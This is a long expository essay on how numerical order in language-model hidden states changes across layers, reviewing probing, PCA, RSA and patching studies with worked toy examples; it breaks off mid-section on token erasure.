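# Loss of geometric order in the later layers of neural networks: lost information or changed function

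## Numbers inside a language model, and four ways their order can change

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The network represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numerical values, which a stack of layers revises step by step. When the pieces of text are numbers, their vectors in the early layers often lie in numerical order along one direction, with the vector for 3 between those for 2 and 4. Several studies have found that this order weakens in later layers.

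The weakening alone is not enough to identify its cause. The network may have lost the number, so that different numbers produce the same vector (information loss). The later layers may organise their vectors for another job, chiefly predicting the next piece of text (functional change). Or the network may still hold the number in another format, for instance as separate digits (change of code). The difference matters because someone who fails to find a concept in a late layer may wrongly conclude that the model can no longer act on it.

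### One sum on its way through the network

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) asked three open language models addition questions such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?" This question passes through every part of a model that matters here.

The three models are decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary of words, parts of words, punctuation marks and digits. LLaMA-2, a family of models from Meta, splits a large number into single digits, so 5678 becomes the four tokens 5, 6, 7 and 8. Llama-3-8B, a later Meta model, treats a number such as 42 as one token. Two token positions recur below. The number position is the token at which the model has processed the whole number, usually its last digit, such as the 8 in 5678. The answer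 position is the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer.

Each token starts out with a vector from a table, the embedding matrix. Every layer then computes two further vectors for each position and adds them on:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l$$

The result $h_l$ is the hidden state, the vector of activations that the network holds for one token after layer $l$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

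Attention moves information from one token to another, and nothing else in the layer does. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. A layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for that token and for every earlier token $j$. The weights sum to 1, and their sizes depend on how well a vector computed from token $i$ (the query) matches a vector computed from token $j$ (the key). The head then adds to position $i$ the weighted sum

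$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j W_{OV}$$

in which the learned matrix $W_{OV}$ settles what part of each state the head copies and where in the receiving state it lands. Since $j$ never exceeds $i$, the state at the 5 cannot depend on the 6, 7 and 8 that follow it. At the 8, attention can gather all four digits. Zhu and colleagues found traces of this gathering when they tested eight-digit numbers: in a number like 12345678, a decoder could recover 12 at the token 2 and 123 at the token 3.

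The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, often called the feed-forward block. Working on one position at a time, it multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The nonlinear step lets the block compute things that no weighted sum of its inputs could.

The output head, also called the unembedding, is a matrix after the last layer that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. In a model that writes numbers digit by digit, the top score at the answer position should go to 6, the first digit of 6912. The model appends the 6 to the text and runs again to get the 9. But training rewards good predictions at every position, and at the 8 of 5678 a likely next token is "and".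 A late hidden state at the number position therefore helps make a prediction that depends little on the size of 5678.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, located where addition happens in the 32-layer Llama-3-8B by removing as much of the computation as they could. On sums of three numbers, they first replaced each token's state after the early layers with an average over many prompts that shared that token but differed in the other numbers. This removes whatever information a token has gathered about its neighbours. The model still worked with the replacement up to 15 layers deep, but collapsed at 16. They then restricted attention so that only the last token could draw on the others, and only in layers 15 and 16 (counting from 0). This reduced network still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full one solved. For products of two numbers the share was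 71%, so the brief transfer accounts for multiplication less well than for addition.

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, examined the answer position in the chat version of the same model. A simple decoder could identify the sum almost perfectly from layer 19 on, but decoding accuracy for its individual digits became high and stable only after about layer 28. Yan also applied the output head to the states of intermediate layers, a technique known as the logit lens. The correct answer token first ranked highest between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. Together, the two studies suggest that the answer position already has the information needed to produce the sum by the middle of the network. If so, a later loss of order at the number position would not necessarily prevent the model from giving the correct sum.

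According to Elhage and colleagues, information persists in its part of the stream unless another layer actively deletes it. They saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do this by computing a component of the state and adding its negative. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it describes the additive structure as ensuring that information is preserved from layer to layer. A component can also fade without being deleted, because each block works on a normalised copy of the state, rescaled to a standard size. If the component stays constant while the rest of the state grows, it makes up less and less of what later blocks receive.

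### From a cloud of points to a score

A hidden state is a point in a space of very many dimensions, and a study of numerical order has to boil a cloud of such points down to a figure. Many studies begin with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with most of the remaining spread, and so on. The share of the total variance that lies along a direction is the explained variance of that direction. Spearman's rank correlation then compares the order of the points along the first direction with numerical order. One replaces the positions $X$ and the numbers $Y$ by their ranks $R(X)$ and $R(Y)$ and takes the ordinary correlation:

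$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R(X), R(Y))}{\sigma(R(X))\,\sigma(R(Y))}$$

A value of 1 means perfect order and 0 means none. PCA does not fix which end of an axis is positive, so −1 also means perfect order. Here, an order score is any measure of how closely hidden states for numbers line up by numerical value.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, used this method with prompts that repeat a few numbers, as in "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=", and collected the state at the last equals sign. In LLaMA-2-7B, at the layer where the main axis explained the most variance, it explained 60% and the rank correlation was 0.97. Larger numbers have more tokens, so length alone might have produced an order. To check this, they ran strings of random letters of matching length through the same model. For these, the main axis explained only 24% of the variance and the rank correlation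 was only 0.45.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does not require an axis. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes how to apply it to both brain recordings and computer models. Researchers measure the distance between the states for every pair of items, enter the distances in a matrix, and correlate that matrix with another one. For numbers, the second matrix can hold the plain numerical differences, such as 1 for the pair (3, 4) and 5 for the pair (2, 7).

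A probe starts from the opposite end. It is a small model that someone trains to predict a quantity from hidden states while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe predicts $\hat{x} = w \cdot h + b$, a weighted sum of the entries of the state plus a constant. Its score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (x - \hat{x})^2}{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average number. An $R^2$ of 1 means exact predictions, and 0 means that the probe does no better than someone who answers with the average every time. A number is decodable from a state when a stated kind of probe can recover it.

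A probe can have a high $R^2$ and still recover numbers imprecisely. Zhu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the logarithms of numbers with two to ten digits. At every layer, $R^2$ was high, but fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number. The wide range of the numbers explains much of this. If the numbers of each length were evenly spread, a probe that detected only the number of digits would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

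PCA and a probe can also give different results for the same model. AlQuabeh and colleagues compared PCA with partial least squares, which uses the true numbers to choose its axis and so works as a linear probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, PCA gave a rank correlation of 0.41 and partial least squares gave 0.93. The two figures come from different layers (1 and 4), each the best fit for its method, so the gap may not be due to the methods alone. Such gaps can arise because PCA chooses the axis with the most variance, and that variance may reflect something other than the number.

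### Eight numbers in two dimensions

A small example shows the gap exactly. In it, $x$ is a whole number from 0 to 7, with each value equally likely, and every hidden state has two coordinates. The network also encodes a second feature $p$, which could be anything else about the token that its predictions depend on. The value of $p$ is +1 for 0, 3, 4 and 7 and −1 for 1, 2, 5 and 6. Both groups add up to 14, so $p$ is uncorrelated with $x$. Identifying $x$ takes 3 bits of information.

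In layer A, the early layer, the state is $(x,\ p/10)$. The main axis is the number itself, which accounts for 99.8% of the variance. A linear probe recovers the number exactly. The order score is 1 and can decline in later layers.

Layer B holds $(0.3x,\ 5p)$. A layer can produce this from A by adding $-0.7x$ to the first coordinate and $4.9p$ to the second. Now $p$ accounts for 98% of the variance, the main axis separates the numbers into two groups unrelated to size, and the order score is 0. A linear probe can still recover $x$ exactly by dividing the first coordinate by 0.3. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) defines the variance that a feature explains as the $R^2$ of a regression from the feature to the states, whereas a probe predicts the feature from the states. In layer B, $x$ therefore explains under 2% of the variance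 in the states, even though a probe can predict $x$ from them with an $R^2$ of 1.

Trained networks do behave like this. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to sort its inputs by two features at once, an easy one that a weighted sum can capture and a hard, highly nonlinear one. It got both right on inputs outside its training data, and its last step treated both the same way. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. The first principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and little trace of the hard one. In RSA, the network also looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone and very different from networks trained on the hard feature alone, so anyone who judged by geometry would have missed that it had learned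 the hard feature too.

Layer C is $(0,\ 5p)$, because the addition has cancelled the first coordinate. The order score is 0, as in layer B, but the probe's $R^2$ is now 0 too, since its best prediction is 3.5 for every number. Only 1 of the 3 bits remains, the one that separates 0, 3, 4 and 7 from the rest, so no decoder can identify the number correctly more than a quarter of the time. RSA barely distinguishes layer B from layer C. The distances correlate with the numerical gaps at −0.11 in layer B and −0.17 in layer C, and the two distance matrices correlate with each other at 0.997.

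Layer D puts the eight numbers on a circle, at $(\cos \pi x/4,\ \sin \pi x/4)$. Consecutive numbers are still adjacent, but 7 is now also next to 0. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA has no main axis, and the order score ranges from 0 to 0.78 depending on which axis the software returns. A linear probe reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.65, because no straight axis can undo the wrap from 7 back to 0. All eight points are distinct, though, so a lookup table recovers $x$ every time. (Circles like this occur in real models as codes for digits.) How well a linear decoder works also depends on the task. A straight line through the centre separates 0 to 3 from 4 to 7 without error, so this layout would be enough for a later layer that uses only whether the number is at least 4.

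| Layer | State for the number x | Main axis | Order score | Correlation of distances with numerical gaps | R² of a linear probe | Bits left, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x, p/10) | x, 99.8% of variance | 1 | above 0.99 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0.3x, 5p) | p, 98% | 0 | −0.11 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (0, 5p) | p, 100% | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 1 |
| D | (cos πx/4, sin πx/4) | none, 50% on any axis | 0 to 0.78 | 0.50 | about 0.65 | 3 |

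Layer B looks better in the table than it would in a real network. In the example, a number always produces the same state, but in a language model the state also depends on the rest of the text. Suppose that this context adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the first coordinate of layer B. The number contributes a variance of $0.09 \times 5.25 = 0.47$ to that coordinate and the noise contributes 1, so the probe's $R^2$ drops to $0.47/1.47$, or about 0.32. The same noise in layer A would leave it at 0.84. Layer B's smaller scale is harmless without noise but greatly reduces $R^2$ here, because a step of one number is less than a third of the noise's standard deviation.

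Averaging 100 noisy states for the same number raises the $R^2$ back to about 0.98, so the states still carry information about the number. A decoder that could infer the context's contribution from elsewhere in the state could subtract it and do as well from a single state. If the context's contribution can't be inferred from the state, some information about the number has been lost, and no decoder can recover all of it from one example. A weak probe result alone doesn't show whether information has been lost or is just hard to read.

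### Present, readable, used

The example separates the questions of whether a hidden state contains a number, whether a given decoder can read that number, and whether the model uses it.

Information is present in a layer if any decoder, however complex, could recover it. Layers A, B and D leave no uncertainty about $x$, and layer C leaves 2 bits. Computation cannot restore information that its input lacks. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) applies this to the last step of a model, where the output scores can hold no more information about the right answer than the final state, and the model's top choice can hold no more than the scores. A wrong answer is poor evidence that the information is gone, because picking the top choice can lose information that the scores still hold. In the paper's example, the right label is 0 or 1, the score for class 0 is always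 0, and the score for class 1 is the label minus 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, so the model always picks class 0, even though that score reveals the label exactly.

In a transformer, the rule applies only to what a layer computes from a single state, because attention can retrieve the number again from another token. If the state at the answer position has lost 5678, the state at the last digit may still hold it. Anyone who reports information loss therefore has to specify the position as well as the layer.

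Whether information is readable depends on the decoder. Kriegeskorte and Kievit distinguish information that is present in a representation from information that is explicit, for example because a linear readout can extract it. In layer D, the information is present but not explicit. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that many researchers take a low probe score to indicate that the property is absent. Lampinen and colleagues offer an extreme counterexample in homomorphic encryption, a family of schemes that can carry out any algebraic computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. Every intermediate result is unreadable without the key, yet the final answer is correct. A network could in principle do its arithmetic this way, using numbers that no simple probe could read. Lampinen and colleagues add that such computation is generally too slow for many practical purposes, which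 may hint at why learning systems tend towards simpler formats.

Whether later computation uses the number is a causal question. Suppose a unit attached to layer B outputs yes if the number is at least 4 and no otherwise, by checking whether the first coordinate exceeds 1.05. It is always right, even though the order score is 0. Adding 0.3 to the first coordinate of the state for 3, which is (0.9, 5), produces exactly the state for 4 and flips the output from no to yes, so the unit relies on the number. If a different unit used only the second coordinate, the same change would have no effect, though the number would still be present and just as easy for a probe to read. Measurements of the states alone therefore cannot distinguish the two units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "leftover" for information that remains from earlier processing but that later computation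 never uses.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on the sum of 5678 and 1234. They used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run to see how the output changes. They took states from a run in which the first number was 9999 and patched them into layer 8 of Mistral-7B. When they replaced the state at the 6, the model answered 7212, the correct sum of 5978 and 1234. When they replaced the state at the 8, it answered 6913, the correct sum of 5679 and 1234. The digits' states at that layer therefore affect the result. Probes could also read the first number at every later token, including ordinary words, but patching those words changed almost nothing, except at the last token of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues conclude that at most positions the model has "memorized" the number and does not use it. However, they probed each position in LLaMA-2-7B and did the patching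 in Mistral-7B, so the comparison combines results from two models.

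## How far numerical order falls in later layers

The clearest claim of a late decline comes from *Do Large Language Models Perceive Orderly Number Concepts as Humans?*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It proposes a metric, orderliness, for how the vectors for numbers lie relative to one another in each layer, and compares this arrangement with the mental number line, the idea from psychology that people picture numbers in order along a line. Orderliness was high in the models' shallow layers and then fell in two phases. Further analysis of LLaMA 3.1, one of Meta's model families, linked the fall to contextualisation and next-token prediction. These findings come from the paper's abstract, which does not give a formula for orderliness, report the size of the fall, or match either phase to a cause.

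Contextualisation adds information from the preceding text to a token's hidden state. Before the first layer, the token 7 has the same vector in every sentence. Attention then adds different information to the 7 in "page 7" and the 7 in "minus 7", and the two states move apart. Once such differences are larger than the difference between 7 and 8, numerical order weakens, even if the number can still be identified from each state. Next-token prediction could also weaken the order by giving similar states to numbers that tend to be followed by the same words. Both explanations are plausible, but a correlation between these processes and the fall in numerical order doesn't show that they cause it.

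The choice of metric also matters. *Aligned at the Start* (2024), a study of the vectors that tokens have before the first layer, defines order without any axis. A number $x$ is locally ordered if it is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of both $x-1$ and $x+1$:

$$x \in \mathrm{top}_k(x-1) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(x+1)$$

With $k = 2$, the circle in the eight-number example passes this test at every point with a number both before and after it, although no single axis shows the order. The same study found that integers cluster by their hundreds. If the clusters were in no particular order, most numbers could still pass the local test even though the rank correlation along any one axis was weak. One order score can therefore fall while another does not.

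### Six models at an equals sign

AlQuabeh and colleagues published figures for six models, though they designed the study to find a number line rather than to measure its decline. They sampled numbers from 1 to 20 and from windows around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1020. They kept the states at the last equals sign of their repetition prompts only for numbers that the model then repeated correctly. For each model, they reported the layer whose main axis explained the most variance. They also reported the layer where partial least squares, the supervised method that uses the true numbers to choose its axis, fitted best.

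The table gives the rank correlations that AlQuabeh and colleagues found, with the layer in brackets. The letters are the length-matched control strings.

| Model (number of layers) | Main axis, numbers | Main axis, letters | Supervised axis, numbers | Supervised axis, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (32) | 0.97 (3) | 0.45 (1) | 0.93 (5) | 0.88 (27) |
| Pythia-2.8B (32) | 0.94 (8) | 0.89 (11) | 0.78 (1) | 0.90 (20) |
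| GPT-2 Large (36) | 0.95 (18) | 0.11 (5) | 0.96 (17) | 0.81 (33) |
| Mistral-7B (32) | 0.96 (3) | 0.89 (14) | 0.88 (7) | 0.86 (29) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 0.41 (1) | 0.56 (1) | 0.93 (4) | 0.93 (16) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16) | 0.93 (4) | 0.57 (1) | 0.91 (6) | 0.93 (10) |

The variance explained by the main axis peaks within the first quarter of the network in five of the six models, and halfway through in GPT-2 Large. This fits the idea that order is strongest early on, but the table doesn't show how far it falls afterwards. AlQuabeh and colleagues chose the layers by explained variance, and they caution that other layers with similar explained variance may look much the same.

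Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit the pattern of high early order. Its main axis explains 48% of the variance at layer 1, a larger share than in four of the other models, but the rank correlation along it is only 0.41, so most of what the axis captures must be something other than numerical order. By layer 4, the supervised axis reaches 0.93. The workshop paper's detailed evidence for a decline from high early order came from the same model family, so the two studies seem to conflict. They may have measured states at different tokens. At layer 1, only one or two attention layers could have moved information about the number to the equals sign, whereas a state at the number's own token doesn't need that transfer.

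The control strings raise a more serious problem. Random letters have no numerical value, but longer strings stand in for larger numbers, and on that basis the main axis reaches 0.89 in both Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the letters even score higher than the numbers. Length can mimic order this well because rank correlation gives so much weight to the large differences. Suppose that a sample contains four equally large groups of numbers, from short to long, and that the hidden states put the groups in the right order but scramble the numbers within each. With $K$ groups, the expected correlation is

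$$\rho \approx 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}$$

which for four groups is 0.94. A model could therefore match most of the scores in the table without distinguishing 990 from 1,000 by anything but their length.

Numbers lie closer to a single line than letters do, with the main axis explaining 31% to 60% of the variance for numbers and 16% to 24% for letters. The supervised fits are also better for numbers in every model, with an $R^2$ of 0.67 to 0.81 against 0.44 to 0.63. But the best supervised layer is always deeper for letters than for numbers, as late as layer 33 of 36 in GPT-2 Large, so length, or something correlated with it, is evidently still readable at that depth. An order score that stays high in late layers could therefore reflect length alone, and a study needs the letter control whether it finds an early peak or no decline.

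### The same relations in different directions

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) avoided the problem of length by using only the numbers 1 to 9. They wrote sentences for several tasks, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" for quantity and "The number after two is three" for succession, and read the hidden state at the number. They tested GPT-2, BERT (a Google model that reads the text on both sides of a word), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics. Most of the results come from three quarters of the way through each network, where a late decline should already be visible.

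To compare the tasks, they used Procrustes analysis, which asks whether two sets of points have the same shape. It shifts, rotates and uniformly rescales one set to fit the other as closely as possible, and then measures the mismatch that remains:

$$M^2 = \min_{s,\,R,\,t} \left\| sXR + \mathbf{1}t^\top - Y \right\|_F^2$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the states for the same numbers in two tasks, $s$ is the scale, $R$ the rotation and $t$ the shift. Suppose one task puts 1, 2 and 3 at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and another puts them at (0, 5), (0, 7) and (0, 9). A quarter turn, a doubling and a shift of 3 carry the first set exactly onto the second, so $M^2$ is 0. But the two lines are at right angles, so a probe that reads the first coordinate would give the same answer for all three numbers in the second task. If the second task swapped the positions of 2 and 3, the best fit would leave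 three quarters of the second set's variance unexplained.

Hu and colleagues found an average mismatch of about 0.010 between tasks, which rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers' identities. The low mismatch has to be judged against the shuffled values, because $M^2$ as defined here also shrinks when the points in $Y$ lie closer together. In the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, the main axes of one task typically captured under 20% of the variance in another, so the tasks used largely different directions. The share was 36% to 42% for two closely related tasks, naming the next number and naming the previous one.

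The evidence that the numbers are in order comes from a separate test, in which the similarity between two numbers' states decreased steadily with numerical distance in most tasks. A match between tasks isn't enough to show order, because two tasks could share a jumbled arrangement. Hu and colleagues left out the tasks about odd and even numbers and about primes, whose states had a different structure. Some of the order may also come from the sentences themselves. In "The number after two is three", the earlier number rises with the later one, and the state at "three" can contain information about both.

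The study is good evidence that small numbers can keep an orderly arrangement deep in a network, and that a fixed axis from one task may miss it in another. It reports no comparison with early layers, so the order may still have declined from an even higher level. Hu and colleagues state only in a footnote, without figures, that both middle and late layers preserve the arrangement.

### Why the scores disagree

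Numerical order can peak near either end of the network, depending on which token is examined. In a second experiment, AlQuabeh and colleagues prompted models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries. They examined the state at the question mark and kept only correct answers. For birth years in Llama-3.1-8B, the best supervised layer was layer 29 of 32, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The prompt doesn't contain the year, so the model has to retrieve it before any order can appear. Similarly, Yan found that in addition the sum became readable at the answer position only in the later layers. The layers where numbers in the prompt lose their order may therefore be the same ones where order appears for a number the model is about to output.

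The correlation for retrieved numbers doesn't always peak in a late layer. For populations in the same model, it peaked at 0.63 in layer 9. In the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation was 0.62 for populations but only 0.03 for birth years.

Prompt and depth can matter as much as position. In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the language components of seven models that process both images and text. They gave each component the sentence "The number is n." for every n from 1 to 100 and measured rank order along the main axis at layer 12. Four components from the Qwen family, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 0.90 and 0.94. Vicuna-7B, a further-trained version of LLaMA-2-7B, scored 0.49, whereas LLaMA-2-7B itself scored 0.97 in the study by AlQuabeh and colleagues. The two results differ in layer, prompt, range of numbers and training, so the gap does not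 establish that order falls from layer 3 to layer 12.

Vicuna's main axis also explained 94% of the variance, even though the numbers were poorly ordered along it. This suggests that something unrelated to numerical value dominated the measurement, perhaps a few coordinates with extreme values. Layer 12 also falls at different relative depths in different models. It is a third of the way through the 36-layer Qwen3 models, but it is the last layer of the text component of CLIP, an older OpenAI model, which scored 0.61.

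A supervised axis can also find numbers that PCA misses, as in layer B of the eight-number example. *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, by Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), reports reconstructing numbers from models' embeddings with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95, even though principal components explained less than 40% of the variance. But a supervised axis combines thousands of coordinates, so it can fit accidental patterns in a small sample, and only a test on fresh data can expose this. Both kinds of axis can also miss an arrangement that isn't a line. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care*, by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, reports that different model families develop equivalent wave-like structures for numbers.

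Averaging states before PCA can change the main axis even when the network stays the same. Suppose that the number contributes a variance of 1 along one direction and the context contributes 4 along another. In PCA on the individual states, the main axis follows the context, and the order score is close to 0. If a researcher first averages each number's states over ten independent contexts, the context's variance drops to 0.4. The main axis then follows the number, and the order score is close to 1. Hu and colleagues averaged the states for most of their analyses. Averaged results describe what a number's states have in common, but the next layer operates on individual states.

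The range of numbers a study tests also affects how much order it finds. Many models space numbers roughly logarithmically, so the gap between 1 and 2 is about 70 times the gap between 99 and 100. A small amount of noise then scrambles the large numbers but leaves the small ones in order, so studies that use only 1 to 9 tend to find more order. Rank correlation does not measure spacing, which may matter for behaviour. Across nine base models, *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* found that models with less compressed number lines compared numbers more accurately, though this is only a correlation.

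The last point on a layer-by-layer curve may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Before the output head, a transformer normalises its final hidden state and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The widely used Hugging Face library applies this step to the last state it returns but not to the earlier ones. The step can enlarge some coordinates and shrink others, which may give PCA a different main axis. A sudden drop or rise at the final layer can therefore come from how the library reports states, so a convincing decline should be visible before that layer.

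### Numbers as strings of digits

Numerical order also competes with the order of digits on the page. In Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, six language models rated the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. The study compared the ratings with two distances. Edit distance counts the digits that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. It is 1 for 100 and 200, but 3 for 199 and 200. The numerical distance is

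$$d(x, y) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left|\log x - \log y\right|\right)$$

apart from a tiny constant that allows for zero. This is the same as 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It comes to 0.5 for 100 and 200 and to 0.005 for 199 and 200, so the two distances rank these pairs in opposite ways.

On average, numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variance in the models' ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and the two together about 73%. When Marjieh and colleagues marked the numbers as strings by writing them inside "str()", the share for numerical distance fell to 41% and the share for edit distance rose to 31%. When they marked the numbers as integers with "int()", edit distance still explained 16%.

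The mixture of numerical and string similarity is also present inside the network. Marjieh and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and chose layer 25 of 32 after comparing all the layers. They trained one probe to predict the numerical distance between the two numbers in the prompt. On a test set of 250,000 pairs, its predictions correlated at 0.917 with the true numerical distance and at 0.393 with edit distance. Some correlation with edit distance is inevitable because the two distances correlate at 0.266. But if the probe's errors were unrelated to the digits, the expected correlation would be only about 0.24 (0.917 × 0.266). The probe's output therefore contains additional string similarity, even though it was trained to predict only numerical distance.

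This affects the model's answers. Marjieh and colleagues asked models which of two test tubes, with concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. The wrong tube, 685, shares more digits with the target. Over thousands of such questions with three-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube about 37% of the time, while GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, did so 0.02% of the time.

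The linear probe still reads numerical distance well from a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, although the model's main axis at the equals sign is poorly ordered as early as layer 1. But the probe measures a relation between two numbers at the answer position, in a task that requires that comparison, so the states at the numbers themselves might still lose their order. And if a layer gives more weight to the digits, numbers such as 100 and 200 will move closer together and the order score will fall, even though the direction that follows numerical value remains intact.

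### How general the decline is

The main evidence for a general late decline comes from the workshop paper. AlQuabeh and colleagues found early peaks in five of six models, and Zhu and colleagues found that probe error rose in late layers, which lends the idea some support. But Hu and colleagues found orderly small numbers deep in their networks, and Cacioli (2026) found that logarithmic order was strongest in later layers. These results do not refute one another, because they come from different tokens, prompts, number ranges and measures.

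It is reasonable to accept that order at the number position weakens with depth in some models, by some measures. There is much less reason to think that this decline is general to language models, or to estimate its typical size. Doing either would require order scores for every layer of the same models, at both the number position and the answer position, with supervised axes tested on fresh data and a control for length. Scoring the two positions separately is especially important given the birth-year result, because a single curve that mixed them could fall, rise or stay flat depending on the prompts.

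## The case that later layers lose the number

By the late layers, keeping the number in the state at its position does little to improve the network's predictions. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) distinguishes two roles of a token's state: helping to predict the next token and holding information for use at other positions. In "the sum of 5678 and 1234", the state at the 8 matters less and less to other positions as depth increases. Mamidanna and colleagues found that two layers in the middle of Llama-3-8B can carry nearly all the information transfer between positions that addition requires. After the last attention step, no other position can read the state, so it serves only to predict the next token. If that token is "and" after both 5678 and 5679, distinguishing the two numbers no longer helps the prediction.

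Losing the difference at that point would not harm the rest of the answer either. When the model writes the second digit of 6912, the new token starts from the first layer. At each early layer, it can attend to the number's state at that same layer, which a late loss does not affect. On this view, the fall in numerical order is a sign that later layers have lost information about the number. Zhu and colleagues also conjecture that a model's encoding of numbers may lose some information.

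### A ceiling on what later layers can hold

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. For a number $X$ and a state $S$ it is

$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X \mid S)$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the number before anyone sees the state and $H(X \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The "bits left" in the eight-number example are values of this quantity.

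The data-processing inequality is the exact form of the rule that computation cannot restore information that its input lacks. If a network computes $S_{l+1}$ from $S_l$ and nothing else, then

$$I(X;S_{l+1}) \le I(X;S_l)$$

The inequality holds because any decoder that works on the later state can be made to work on the earlier one by computing the next layer first. The inequality allows loss but does not require it, and the two sides are equal if the layer never maps two different states to the same one.

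In a transformer, $S_l$ has to stand for the states of all positions together. A single position $i$ draws on every position up to its own, so the limit for its state $h_{l+1,i}$ is

$$I(X;h_{l+1,i}) \le I(X;\,h_{l,1},\dots,h_{l,i})$$

The right-hand side can be much larger than $I(X;h_{l,i})$, the information in the same position one layer earlier, because attention can bring in the number from other positions. The number position can also lose the number after another position has copied it, while the total across positions stays the same.

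When a model answers correctly, every earlier layer must have held enough information to produce the answer, but not necessarily at the number's position. A wrong answer is even weaker evidence, because late components can suppress a correct count.

### Forgetting under different training objectives

Voita and colleagues took their explanation for forgetting from the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby and others proposed in 1999. It states that a good representation $T$ of an input $X$, for the purpose of predicting $Y$, maximises

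$$I(T;Y) - \lambda\, I(T;X)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of each bit that the representation keeps about the input. Ordinary training has no such price, because it only reduces prediction errors. The principle therefore makes forgetting plausible but does not prove that it happens. There may still be some pressure to forget, because useless detail takes up part of the limited range in each block's normalised input.

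To measure the effect of the training objective, Voita and colleagues trained the same six-layer transformer on the same text for three tasks. One model predicted the next word from the words before it. Another recovered words that the researchers had hidden or replaced, which is called masked language modelling and is how BERT was trained. The third translated from English. They then collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, sorted each layer's states for these occurrences into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between the cluster and the input token.

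In the next-word model, information about the input token decreased from layer to layer while information about the next token increased. The decrease was much milder in the translation model, whose later stages probably need the exact word. In the masked model, information about the input token fell and then recovered in the top two layers. A whole layer cannot regain information that an earlier layer lost, so Voita and colleagues infer that the extra information came from other tokens. They also cite a 2018 finding by Zhang and Bowman that input words were easier to identify from untrained recurrent networks than from trained ones. Depth alone therefore does not seem to cause the loss, and what a network learns to predict appears to matter more.

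However, the estimates depend on the clusters. Suppose that a state holds a number $x$ from 0 to 7 and an unrelated feature $c$, also from 0 to 7, with all 64 combinations equally likely. An early layer has the states $(x,\ c/10)$ and a late layer has $(x/10,\ c)$. Sorting each layer's states into eight clusters groups them by $x$ in the early layer and by $c$ in the late one. The estimated information about $x$ drops from 3 bits to 0, although the first coordinate still determines $x$. Voita and colleagues confirmed their curves with a second test, which counted how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word, but in this example that test would also miss $x$ in the late layer. Their results show that a word's identity became a less prominent part of the state, but not that it was gone.

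### Tokens that disappear into words

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found a more abrupt kind of information loss in two much larger models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For every layer, they trained linear probes on general text to identify the current token, one of the three tokens before it, or the next token. They then tested the probes on prompts about subjects such as "Star Wars", using only prompts that the model completed correctly.

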